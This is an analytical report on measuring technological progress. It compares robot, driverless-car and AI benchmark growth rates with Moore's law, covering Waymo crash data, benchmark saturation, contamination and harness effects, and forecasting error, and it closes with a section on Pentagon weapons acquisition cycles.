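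Two races a year apart are poor evidence for a trend. The half-marathon winner averaged about 25 kilometres an hour, and at the same rate of growth the winning speed would pass 250 in two more years. The early gains probably came from solving basic problems such as overheating motors. Honor cooled its robot's motors with a liquid system adapted from its phones. Speed is also a poor measure of other skills. The Honor robot hit a barricade, fell and stayed down until people stood it up. At the Games, according to Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive*, the first two robots to beat Usain Bolt's record ended their runs by crashing into a padded wall.

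Benchmarks for handling objects cover more useful work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks two, including RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The best success rate on RLBench rose from 48% in 2022 to 89.4%, according to ZDNet Korea's *똑똑한 휴머노이드 로봇, 가사노동은 초보…"집안 일 성공률 12%* (2026). Whether this was faster than Moore's law depends on whether one counts successes or failures. If the rise took three years, the success rate grew about 1.2-fold a year, which is slower than Moore's law. But the failure rate fell from 52% to 10.6%, so the average number of attempts per failure rose from 1.9 to 9.4, or 1.7-fold a year, which is faster.

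RLBench is also close to saturation, but robots do much worse on harder tasks. Bug's *Humanoidni roboti ne uspijevaju dovršiti skoro 90 posto kućanskih zadataka* reports that the best system on BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of 1,000 simulated household activities, fully completed only 12.4% of its tasks. That result covers a single year, so it can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

Robotics has no counterpart to METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index, partly because trials on real robots are slow. Someone usually has to reset the objects and the robot after each attempt, and the startup Pantograph needed a day and a half to run 160 trials on six robots. Most benchmarks therefore have only tens of tasks, and the choice of tasks can decide the ranking. GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, despite doing badly at precise movements, because many of the tasks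 tested general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number. RoboArena relies on volunteers to compare robot systems in pairs. According to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, they often left their evaluations unfinished, so some rankings rest on few trials. Most leading American companies do not submit their best systems to independent tests.

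Without such a series, nobody can show that robots in general are improving faster or more slowly than Moore's law. The available records support only narrower claims:

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the Beijing half-marathon winner | 2025 to 2026 | 3.2 times |
| Speed of the fastest robot over 100 metres | 2025 to 2026 | more than 2.2 times |
| Attempts per failure on RLBench | 2022 to about 2025 | 1.7 times |
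| Success rate on RLBench | 2022 to about 2025 | 1.2 times |
| Industrial robots in use | 2024 to 2025 | 1.09 times |
| Moore's law, for comparison | | 1.41 times |

Humanoid robot prices are falling, but by an uncertain amount. The Stanford review puts average selling prices as high as $200,000 in 2024. For 2026, Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI's house of disorder* (2026) cites a forecast of about 60,000 robots and $1.6 billion in revenue, or roughly $27,000 each. Together, these figures would mean that prices fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. But the 2024 figure is the top of a range, and a growing share of small, simple robots would lower the average even if no model became cheaper. A Unitree G1 costs $13,500 and a Figure robot about $130,000, but they can't do the same work. To measure the decline properly, researchers would need to track the price of a robot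 that can do a fixed job, as Emberson and Roodman did for AI models. No such price series exists for humanoids.

Records of the number of robots in use go back further. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots worldwide in 2025, up 9% in a year. At that rate, the total doubles every eight years. Humanoid shipments grew much faster from a tiny base, reaching 19,100 in the first half of 2026, 3.7 times as many as a year earlier. Both figures depend on what customers buy as well as on what robots can do. Most industrial robots still repeat fixed movements, so their number could keep rising for years without the robots becoming more capable.

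## Driverless cars and the problem of rare failures

Driverless cars have a longer public record than robots that handle objects, and companies testing them in California have had to report failures since 2014. This record is the best available evidence of how fast an autonomous system improves once it basically works.

### From the desert to city streets

In October 1995 Navlab V, an experimental vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University, crossed the United States from Washington, D.C., to San Diego. According to Scientific American, a laptop running 25 million instructions a second drove it more than 95% of the time, and a person drove the rest.

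DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted vehicles that needed no such help. In March 2004 it offered $1 million for completing a desert route from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. DARPA's *Grand Challenge* reports that none of the 15 finalists finished and that the best vehicle, also from Carnegie Mellon, travelled 7.3 miles. DARPA held a second, 132-mile race in October 2005. DARPA (2014) reports that 195 teams entered and five vehicles completed the course. Stanford University's Stanley won the $2 million prize in 6 hours 53 minutes, averaging 19 miles an hour.

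The best distance had risen 18-fold in 19 months, equivalent to doubling every four and a half months. But the 2005 figure is only the length of the course, and nobody knows how much further the five finishers could have gone. The desert also had no traffic, so the Urban Challenge of November 2007 put the vehicles in a mock city, where they had to deal with each other and with cars driven by people. Six of the 11 finalists finished, and Carnegie Mellon's Boss won.

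### Why distance between failures matters

Once a vehicle has completed a course, its success rate is a poor measure of further progress. Passengers care about how far the car goes, on average, between failures. Developers find and fix the most common failures first, and the rarer ones that remain take longer to find.

A car that fails once every 1,000 miles needs a 1,000-fold improvement, or about ten doublings, to fail only once every million miles. Ten doublings take 20 years at the pace of Moore's law, and just under six years at one doubling every seven months, METR's original figure for time horizons.

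Matching human drivers on deaths takes longer still. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, or one every 92 million miles. A car that has one fatal failure per 1,000 miles would need 16.5 doublings to match that rate, which would take 33 years at Moore's pace and nearly ten at the faster pace. So a car that works on almost every trip can still be many years from being safe enough, even if it improves exponentially.

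### California's disengagement reports

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, which are occasions when the safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or another concern. Dividing test miles by disengagements gives a simple measure of distance between failures. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog did this for the year to November 2025 in Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers*:

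| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox (owned by Amazon) | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo (owned by Google's parent company) | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Companies have a lot of leeway over what they report as a disengagement, and they choose where to test, so these figures don't show that Zoox's cars are three times as reliable as Waymo's. A company that moves its test cars from quiet suburbs to a city centre will probably report more disengagements even if its software has improved. Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles to 646 in one year, and the reports alone can't show whether its cars got worse or its tests got harder. Zoox's figure is also based on only 20 disengagements, so its true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles.

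The reports also leave out the most advanced driving. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) lists what they exclude, which is simulations, tests in other states and all driving under deployment permits, the permits that cover commercial services. Test mileage also varies widely. It fell by half to 4.5 million miles, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). A year later it was back above 9 million.

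The department says the reports are not meant for comparing companies. Hawkins, in *Everyone hates California’s self-driving car reports*, called them a reminder of how few ways there are to measure success. California now plans to replace disengagements with other measures, including traffic violations, hard braking, vehicles that get stuck and total miles driven.

### Waymo's miles and crashes

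Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It publishes how far its cars have travelled without a driver, and compares their number of crashes with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas.

| Data up to | Total driverless miles | Injury crashes, against human drivers | Serious-injury crashes, against human drivers |
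|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 1 million | | |
| June 2024 | 22 million | | |
| September 2025 | 127 million | | |
| December 2025 | 170 million | 82% fewer | 92% fewer |
| March 2026 | 221 million | | 94% fewer |
| June 2026 | 270 million | 82% fewer | 95% fewer |

The first row comes from Waymo (2023). The September 2025 total comes from CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), and the December, March and June figures come from Waymo's later updates.

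Waymo's cumulative mileage grew 12-fold in the two years to June 2026, or 3.5-fold a year. A running total can keep rising steeply after growth has slowed, so monthly mileage is a better guide. It averaged about 7 million miles from July 2024 to September 2025 and about 16 million over the following nine months, which is 2.3-fold growth in a year. It was roughly flat in the first half of 2026, at about 50 million miles a quarter. However, these figures cover only five metropolitan areas, and Waymo was opening in others at the same time.

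Even 2.3-fold growth is well ahead of Moore's law, but it measures how fast Waymo can raise money, build cars and get permits. It doesn't show that the cars are becoming safer.

Waymo's injury crash rate, by contrast, was 82% below the human rate in December and still 82% below it in June, after another 100 million miles. Allowing for rounding, the rate on those extra miles must have been 80–84% below the human rate, so there was little or no improvement. That may understate progress if Waymo moved onto harder roads in the meantime.

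Waymo's reported reduction in serious-injury crashes rose from 92% to 95%, but the whole change could come from driving 100 million more miles without another such crash. The March figure of 94% corresponds to 47 fewer crashes, which implies that human drivers would have had about 50 and Waymo had about three. The percentages for December and June also imply about three. Even if the cars had not improved at all, there would have been about a one-in-six chance of driving those extra miles without another serious-injury crash.

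Waymo's safety figures come from the company itself, and Hawkins reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. The best independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers. IIHS reviewed federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a human driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. It had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

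Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco, and 4% above it in Austin, where there was little data. If Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco, its average could get worse even while its cars improved in every city. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

Crashes are only one kind of failure, and a very safe car can still need frequent human help. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for advice. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has tracked his own forecasts since 2018, writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that companies don't say how often this happens, but that people believe it is every few miles. He thinks this rate will decide whether the services make money. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December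 2025, so many Waymo cars asked for confirmation at once that staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked intersections. No public data series shows how fast the need for help is falling.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out in 2016 how far a fleet would have to drive to prove that it was safe. If a car fails on any given mile with probability F, its chance of getting through that mile is R = 1 − F, and its chance of driving n miles without failing is Rⁿ. A clean record is convincing only if a car no better than the benchmark would have been unlikely to achieve it. For confidence C, usually 95%, the distance needed is

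n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To show with 95% confidence that they fail less than F times per mile, driverless cars must travel about 3/F miles without a failure when F is small. For the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles without a death.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, also calculated the miles needed when some failures do occur:

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
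|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than human drivers' (with no failures at all) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate is 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

"Driving to Safety" concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles required. At the time, Google had 55 cars, which had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015. Waymo's taxis now cover that distance in less than three days, but the company gathered most of its safety evidence after putting the cars into service.

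Waymo's 270 million miles exceed every figure in the injury and crash columns, so there is strong evidence that its cars cause fewer injuries where they operate. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's total is just short of the 275 million miles required, and that threshold assumes no deaths. By the same method, one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles and two to about 580 million. Showing a 20% lower death rate would take Waymo more than 50 years at its current 200 million miles a year, though a larger safety advantage would take fewer miles to show.

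Rare failures also make it hard to measure a rate of improvement. If the distance between failures doubles, the cars have to drive twice as far to produce the same number of failures. Suppose that distance doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year, while annual mileage grew 2.3-fold. The number of failures each year would fall by about 30%, so estimates of the failure rate would get less precise as the cars got safer. Major software updates add to the problem, because miles driven with an old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

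### Forecasts and what happened

In November 2010 the economics writer Ryan Avent predicted that his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed and bet him $500. Avent would win if, on her 16th birthday in 2026, someone without a driver's licence could legally get into a self-driving car in Washington, D.C., give it an address in Philadelphia, take a nap and wake up there. Under the terms in *A Bet* (Lee, 2010), the car had to be commercially available and drive without any human help, in the car or from a distance.

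Lee gave four reasons for doubt. Self-driving cars of the time relied on a person to take over in difficult situations. Turning a prototype into a product usually takes longer than people expect, especially when a fault can kill. Manufacturers would face large lawsuits even if their cars were safer than human drivers, and regulators would be slow to approve them. He thought the legal work would begin in earnest only after the cars had shown good safety records, so the delays would add up.

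The bet came due in March 2026, and Lee won. Driverless taxis were carrying passengers without driving licences around several American cities, but not from Washington to Philadelphia. Lee had also guessed that software might match human drivers in the 2020s, and the crash data fit that guess. He expected the cars to appear first under an authoritarian Asian government such as China's or Singapore's, but Waymo started in Phoenix and announced its plans for Singapore only this year.

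Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, was too optimistic about self-driving taxis. In 2016 he put the chance that they would operate in ten US cities by July 2023 at 60%, and he lost about a dozen even-odds bets on it. In *Self driving car bets* (2023), he concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much larger than benchmark scores suggest. His new median estimate for reaching ten of the 50 largest US cities was two and a half years, or about January 2026. This forecast was only a little early. In July 2026 Waymo described a network of more than ten cities where anyone could hail a ride, although it opened fully in Dallas and Houston only in August.

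Company executives made much worse predictions than Brooks. He keeps a list of 20 of their predictions about self-driving cars, mostly made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. Brooks himself has been too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service would pick up and drop off passengers anywhere they liked in a major US city before 2032. By his own account, Waymo offered what looked and felt like such a service eight years early, though with remote human help.

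Another bet, described in codinghorror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, is still open. The programmers Jeff Atwood and John Carmack bet $10,000 on whether cars that can drive themselves in all conditions will be on sale for passenger use in major cities by 1 January 2030. Atwood bet that they won't be. No such car exists yet, and Waymo's cars drive only in mapped areas and under certain conditions.

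### Would learned systems improve faster?

Some researchers think driverless cars improved slowly because of how engineers built them. In a post for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, Yuhao Zhu and three co-authors call the older approach Autonomy 1.0. It splits driving into separate modules, such as recognising objects, locating the car on a detailed map, predicting what other road users will do and planning a route. Engineers write many of the rules by hand, and these often don't work in a new city. A change to one module can disrupt others that depend on it, and test fleets need people to drive them and label their data. As a result, progress depends on how many engineers a company can hire.

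The Autonomy 2.0 proposal is for a few neural networks that learn from data to handle most of a driving system's tasks, with developers testing them mainly in realistic simulations. Its evidence comes partly from Apollo, an open-source driving system. Of more than 400 reported problems with Apollo's planning module, 47% were situations that its rules didn't handle. Apollo's perception software has ten times as much code as BEVFormer, a learned alternative that performs very well. The proposal estimates that simulation makes testing 90 times cheaper and 1,000 times more productive, for a combined gain of about 100,000-fold.

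A gain of that size equals 16.6 doublings, or 33 years of Moore's law, but it would be a single step in the cost and speed of testing, not a yearly rate. Simulated miles reveal a rare failure only if the simulator reproduces the conditions that cause it, and the rarest failures are often ones nobody has thought to simulate. Kalra and Paddock also recommended simulation but warned that some uncertainty would remain.

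If software learns from data, a larger fleet should make it better, so growth in miles could speed up growth in safety. Waymo's figures for the first half of 2026 don't show this yet. Its total mileage rose by more than half, but its injury-crash rate barely changed. Its expansion gives the idea some support, because it doubled its number of cities in about a year. That would be hard if engineers had to rewrite much of the software for each city, though Waymo also had billions of dollars to spend.

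Learned systems also depend more on the computer in the car. A reader of Christiano's post calculated that Tesla's driving chip used about 36 watts, which reduced the car's range by less than 1%. A chip drawing ten times as much power would reduce it by about 6%, and another tenfold increase would cripple the car. Some robots can avoid this limit by using remote servers, but a car can't wait for a distant data centre before braking. Faster progress in language models running in data centres therefore won't automatically carry over to cars or military drones.

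## Why different rates of progress are hard to compare

Waymo's monthly mileage grew 2.3-fold in a year, METR's time horizons are growing tenfold a year, and transistor counts grow 1.41-fold a year. Ranking these growth rates means little if it makes no sense to say that one of the quantities doubled, if researchers changed how they measured one of them, or if the figures cover very different stretches of time.

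### Scales with and without a true zero

Transistor counts, prices, speeds and distances are measured on ratio scales, which have a true zero and a fixed unit, so one chip can have exactly twice as many transistors as another. Temperature in degrees Celsius is measured on an interval scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the point at which water freezes. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race.

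Benchmark scores are usually only an ordinal measure of ability, meaning that they rank systems without measuring how much better one is than another. If one pupil gets eight sums right out of ten and another gets four, the first is probably better at arithmetic but not necessarily twice as good, and an easier set of sums would give a different ratio. "Twice as fast as Moore's law" can therefore have a clear meaning for the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score but not for growth in ability.

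The choice of scale can change a growth rate enormously. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built a test from 240 real projects, most of them supplied by freelancers, in fields such as architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human graders compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the AI succeeds only if a reasonable client would accept its work as the commissioned job. In October 2025 the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's web page for that model, gives its score as 41.3% in November 2026. There are at least three ways to express this improvement:

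| What changed | October 2025 | November 2026 | Change | Doubling or halving time | Success rate after another such year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects done acceptably | 2.5% | 41.3% | 17-fold rise | 3 months | 682%, which is impossible |
| Odds of success | 1 to 39 | 1 to 1.4 | 27-fold rise | 2.6 months | 95% |
| Projects failed | 97.5% | 58.7% | 1.7-fold fall | 17 months | 65% |

Each row is correct, and the best choice depends on the purpose. A client who pays for finished projects gets 17 times as many from the newer agent. An employer who redoes every failed project has only about 40% less work to redo. Odds suit researchers who track ability over time, because METR's and Epoch AI's formulas both use them.

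Chance also affects the three figures differently, and growth factors that start near zero are both the largest and the least certain. Mazeika and colleagues score agents on a private set of 230 projects, so 2.5% is only about six successes. That is compatible with a true success rate of about 1% to 6%, so the rise in successes could be anywhere from 7-fold to more than 40-fold. The fall in failures would still be between 1.6-fold and 1.7-fold.

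The index also measures dollars earned, which is the total that professionals charged for the projects the AI completes. This measure has a true zero and a unit that means something outside the test. The projects are worth about $144,000 in total, but their average price of $633 is far above the median of $200, so a few large jobs account for much of the money. An agent that completed mostly small jobs could therefore have a high success rate but low earnings.

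### Tests built to be just out of reach

Benchmark developers look for tasks that current models fail. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the ARC-AGI puzzles as hard for AI systems but easy for people. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that progress on the original puzzles in 2024, when OpenAI's o3 also did very well, showed the need for a harder version.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, describes a third version in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of 135 simple video games with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The foundation had ten people try each game and kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. In March 2026 the best AI model scored 0.5%. OpenAI's models then improved as follows:

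| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize lists the 100% score on its results page, and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter quotes the organisation's 70.3% figure.

A benchmark built from tasks that models failed is almost certain to show very fast growth at first, because scores start near zero and the first few successes multiply them many times over. When scores approach 100%, researchers move on to a harder test, so a graph of the newest benchmarks never shows a slow phase. Engineers, by contrast, have counted transistors since the 1960s without switching to a new quantity whenever growth slowed.

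The scoring rule also distorts comparisons of progress. The score for each level of a game is the square of the player's efficiency compared with people. If a model needs ten times as many actions as the human baseline, its efficiency is 10% and its score is 1%. A model that improves from four times as many actions to twice as many doubles its efficiency, but its score rises fourfold, from 6.25% to 25%. The foundation had a good reason to square the efficiency, since this separates near-human play from clumsy play. But anyone who treats the score like a transistor count would find twice as many doublings as there were in efficiency.

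After saturation the opposite happens, and real progress no longer shows in the score. With the adapted setup at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A later model that needed even fewer could hardly score higher, because the total is capped at 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra gained only 0.1 points on this setup but almost eight on the standard one. ARC-AGI-3 was saturated on the adapted setup within about six months, whereas the first ARC-AGI test lasted from 2019 to 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra also saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier, with 98%, and the hacking test ExploitBench, with 100%.

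The Remote Labor Index is also a selected sample. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that involve dealing with other people, and projects whose results graders could not open on their web platform. The final set covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean AI can do 41% of all freelance work.

### Leaked questions and changed setups

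Models learn from huge collections of text, which may include a benchmark's questions or others very like them. A model can train only on text that existed when it was built, so newer models are more likely to have trained on an old test's questions. This contamination tends to raise later scores more than earlier ones, which exaggerates growth.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports strong evidence that the training data for Google's Gemini 3 included a lot of ARC-AGI data. The ARC-AGI puzzles use coloured squares, which the test files represent as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. ARC Prize's instructions to the model mentioned neither the test nor the colours, but Gemini called the 3s green and the 6s magenta in its written reasoning. The paper adds that developers could have trained the model this way without copying the private questions, because they can have a model write similar puzzles,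 check its solutions with a program, and train it on millions of them.

For its third version, the foundation made only 25 games public and kept 110 private, and the private games have mostly different rules. Mazeika and colleagues published only ten of their 240 projects. These precautions reduce leaks, but developers can still train models on similar tasks they make themselves.

Sometimes a model's score changes because of the software around it, known as its harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at the benchmark's games. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest part of the game record once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old part of the record instead, the same model's score on the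 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize's adapted setup keeps the reasoning in a similar way. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra relied on the 99.9% from the adapted setup, while the benchmark's own software gave 62.7%. Comparing that 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in July would suggest a 13-fold rise in two months, but on the standard setup the score rose eightfold. GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard setup also varied with effort, from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort.

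Both setups are defensible, since the standard one treats every company's model alike and the adapted one lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now reports both. Scores become hard to compare when one line on a graph mixes the two setups, or when researchers build a harness around particular questions. In early testing, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one public game without a special harness, and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed using a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

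Safety measures can also make it unclear what a score measures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked some test questions. Evaluators could count a blocked question as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer it. In one test, the older model was used on about 8% of tasks, so the score partly reflected its performance.

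### Three years against sixty

The transistor record covers about sixty years, while many of the AI series cover only two to five. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much the length of a record matters. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Their model of a falling cost is

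y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock. Each year starts where the previous one ended, so the shocks accumulate.

A forecaster who doesn't know μ can estimate it from the last m yearly changes and extend it τ years into the future. If the typical size of a yearly shock is K, the average squared error, measured in units of K², is

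(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks, which no one can foresee. The term τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated trend, which grows with every year that the forecaster extends it and shrinks with a longer record. The fraction in front allows for the fact that the forecaster must also estimate K. Taking the square root gives the typical error in units of one year's shock:

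| Yearly changes in the record | Forecast 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.1 |
| 15 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 5.3 |

For the cost of a transistor, K was 0.24. A ten-year forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of about 6.4 if it were based on five yearly changes, and about 2.3 if it were based on sixty. With three or fewer yearly changes, the formula gives no finite answer. Quarterly data would help only a little, because the estimated trend depends on just the first and last points.

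To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts from various past dates, each using only the previous six years of data and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the formula predicts, and shrank when the forecasts used longer records. They were about 1.4 times as large as the simple formula implies, because a shock in one year tends to continue into the next.

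Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared several forecasting rules on similar data. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their finding that technological progress can be forecast, with the square root of the logarithmic error increasing linearly with the forecast horizon. The error itself therefore grows at an increasing rate.

The two best rules were Moore's law, in which cost falls steadily over time, and Wright's law, in which cost falls as the total number of units ever produced grows. Farmer and Lafond describe the two as roughly tied. If Wright's law is correct, one technology can improve faster per year than another because its production grows faster, even when each doubling of production brings the same saving. AI developers have raised their training budgets 3.5-fold a year, so some of AI's lead over chips may come from faster-growing spending.

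Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies were less predictable. The typical shock was about three-quarters as large as the yearly improvement, on a logarithmic scale. If AI prices fall 13-fold a year, the typical shock would be a factor of about seven, so a 2-fold fall one year and a 90-fold fall the next would both be ordinary. This extrapolates far beyond the fastest technology in their data, DNA sequencing, whose cost fell about 2.3-fold a year, so it is only a rough warning against reading much into one or two years of AI data.

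### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

Technologies often follow an S-curve, in which improvement is slow at first, then rapid, and finally levels off near a limit. The usual formula is

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

A logistic curve has the form y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed of growth and t₀ is the date at which y reaches half the ceiling. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, so the curve is almost exactly exponential. During that period, a curve with a high ceiling and a late t₀ can have nearly the same values as one with a low ceiling and an early t₀.

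For example, take three invented technologies that start at 1 and at first double every year:

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1 million | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| 8 | 204 | 256 | 256 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 970 | 31,728 | 32,768 |

After five years, the lowest ceiling has made a difference of only 3%. Ordinary measurement error would hide that, so no statistical method can reliably find the ceiling from the first five years of data. By year 15, the technology with the lowest ceiling has nearly stopped improving, and the one with the highest is 33 times ahead of it.

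Processor clock speeds rose rapidly and then levelled off. A forecaster in 1995 who looked only at past speeds would have had no warning of this, but one who understood leakage current might have seen it coming. Understanding the mechanism behind a trend can therefore reveal a limit that the data don't show. In AI, the clearest known limit of this kind is the money available for training.

A benchmark's maximum score is not a limit on the technology it tests. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stopped at 100% because the test ended there, so they don't measure the limits of AI. Researchers use S-curves to forecast technologies, and *Beyond S-curves* (2022) cites a study that did so for two-legged walking robots in Japan.

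Progress can also speed up instead of levelling off. Farmer and Lafond mention studies that found computers improved faster than exponentially over very long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only for spans of 50 years or less. They acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but found that the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasts useless.

### When imperfect measures agree

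The AI measurements are still useful. An ordinal scale shows which of two systems is better, and a conclusion is much safer if it holds on every reasonable scale. In the Remote Labor Index, progress is faster than Moore's law even by the slowest measure, the 1.7-fold fall in failures. For the robot-arm benchmark RLBench, whether progress is faster than Moore's law depends on the scale.

Algorithmic efficiency, prices at a fixed score and time horizons have different weaknesses, so agreement among them is also better evidence than any one of them. A leaked exam question, for example, would distort a price study but not METR's timing of human programmers. If most of the central estimates are well above 1.41 a year, unrelated mistakes probably don't explain it.

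Some of the measures' errors probably have a common cause, which makes the agreement between measures less convincing. Many of the tests lean towards mathematics and programming, and benchmark developers choose tasks that separate the newest models. Both tendencies could inflate several measures at once. The agreement is therefore good evidence that AI is improving quickly at the kinds of work these tests cover, but weaker evidence about other work. It doesn't show how many times faster than chips AI is improving.

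### Conditions for a fair comparison

A rate of AI progress can fairly be set beside a rate of chip progress under four conditions:

- Both rates describe the same kind of quantity, such as the price of a fixed service. Comparing training budgets with transistor counts sets money spent against engineering.
- The quality of what people measure stays fixed. Farmer and Lafond contrast electricity, where a kilowatt-hour is the same at any date, with television sets, which became so much better that their price alone is misleading. A benchmark score resembles a kilowatt-hour only if the questions haven't leaked and the setup hasn't changed.
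- The periods match. Two years of AI progress should stand beside the same two years of chips, or beside the fastest two years in the history of chips.
- Each rate comes with its uncertainty, including the uncertainty from choosing one reasonable method over another.

Prices come closest to meeting all four. Gundlach and colleagues studied a period within the three years covered by Epoch AI's price-performance figures for chips. Even the low end of their range for GPQA Diamond, a 2.4-fold fall in cost a year, is above the top of the range for chips, 1.66-fold. Their range for SWE-bench Verified and Zhu's range for the typical model on the market both overlap with the range for chips. So the cost of reaching a fixed science score fell faster than the cost of computing, but these data can't establish the same for software repair or for the typical price of AI.

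## Defence acquisition cycles and the pace of AI

The acquisition cycle is the time from a stated military need to equipment in service. It can last more than a decade for aircraft, ships and missiles, which can then serve for several more decades. When the cycle is much longer than a generation of chips or AI models, the electronics built into a new weapon can be old by the time it enters service. By contrast, a company that rents AI can switch to a better model soon after its release.

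### How the Pentagon buys a major weapon

The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since 2025. Its traditional process for a major weapon has five steps, which partly overlap:

- **Requirement:** One of the services, such as the Navy, identifies a need and sets out what the new weapon must do. Officials then compare ways of meeting the need in a study called an analysis of alternatives.
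- **Budget:** The service requests money, which Congress usually approves one year at a time. Officials start planning each budget about two years before they can spend it.
- **Development:** A company wins the contract, designs the weapon and builds prototypes.
- **Testing:** Engineers check the weapon against its specification. US law also requires field tests in realistic combat conditions, with ordinary troops as users.
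- **Fielding:** The weapon reaches initial operational capability when some units have it and can operate and maintain it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, tracks 75 major defence programmes. Most expect to spend more than $1 billion on development or more than $4.5 billion on procurement. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the 43 programmes that had reached initial operational capability took an average of 132 months (11 years) to do so. Another 17 expected to take 149 months (more than 12 years).

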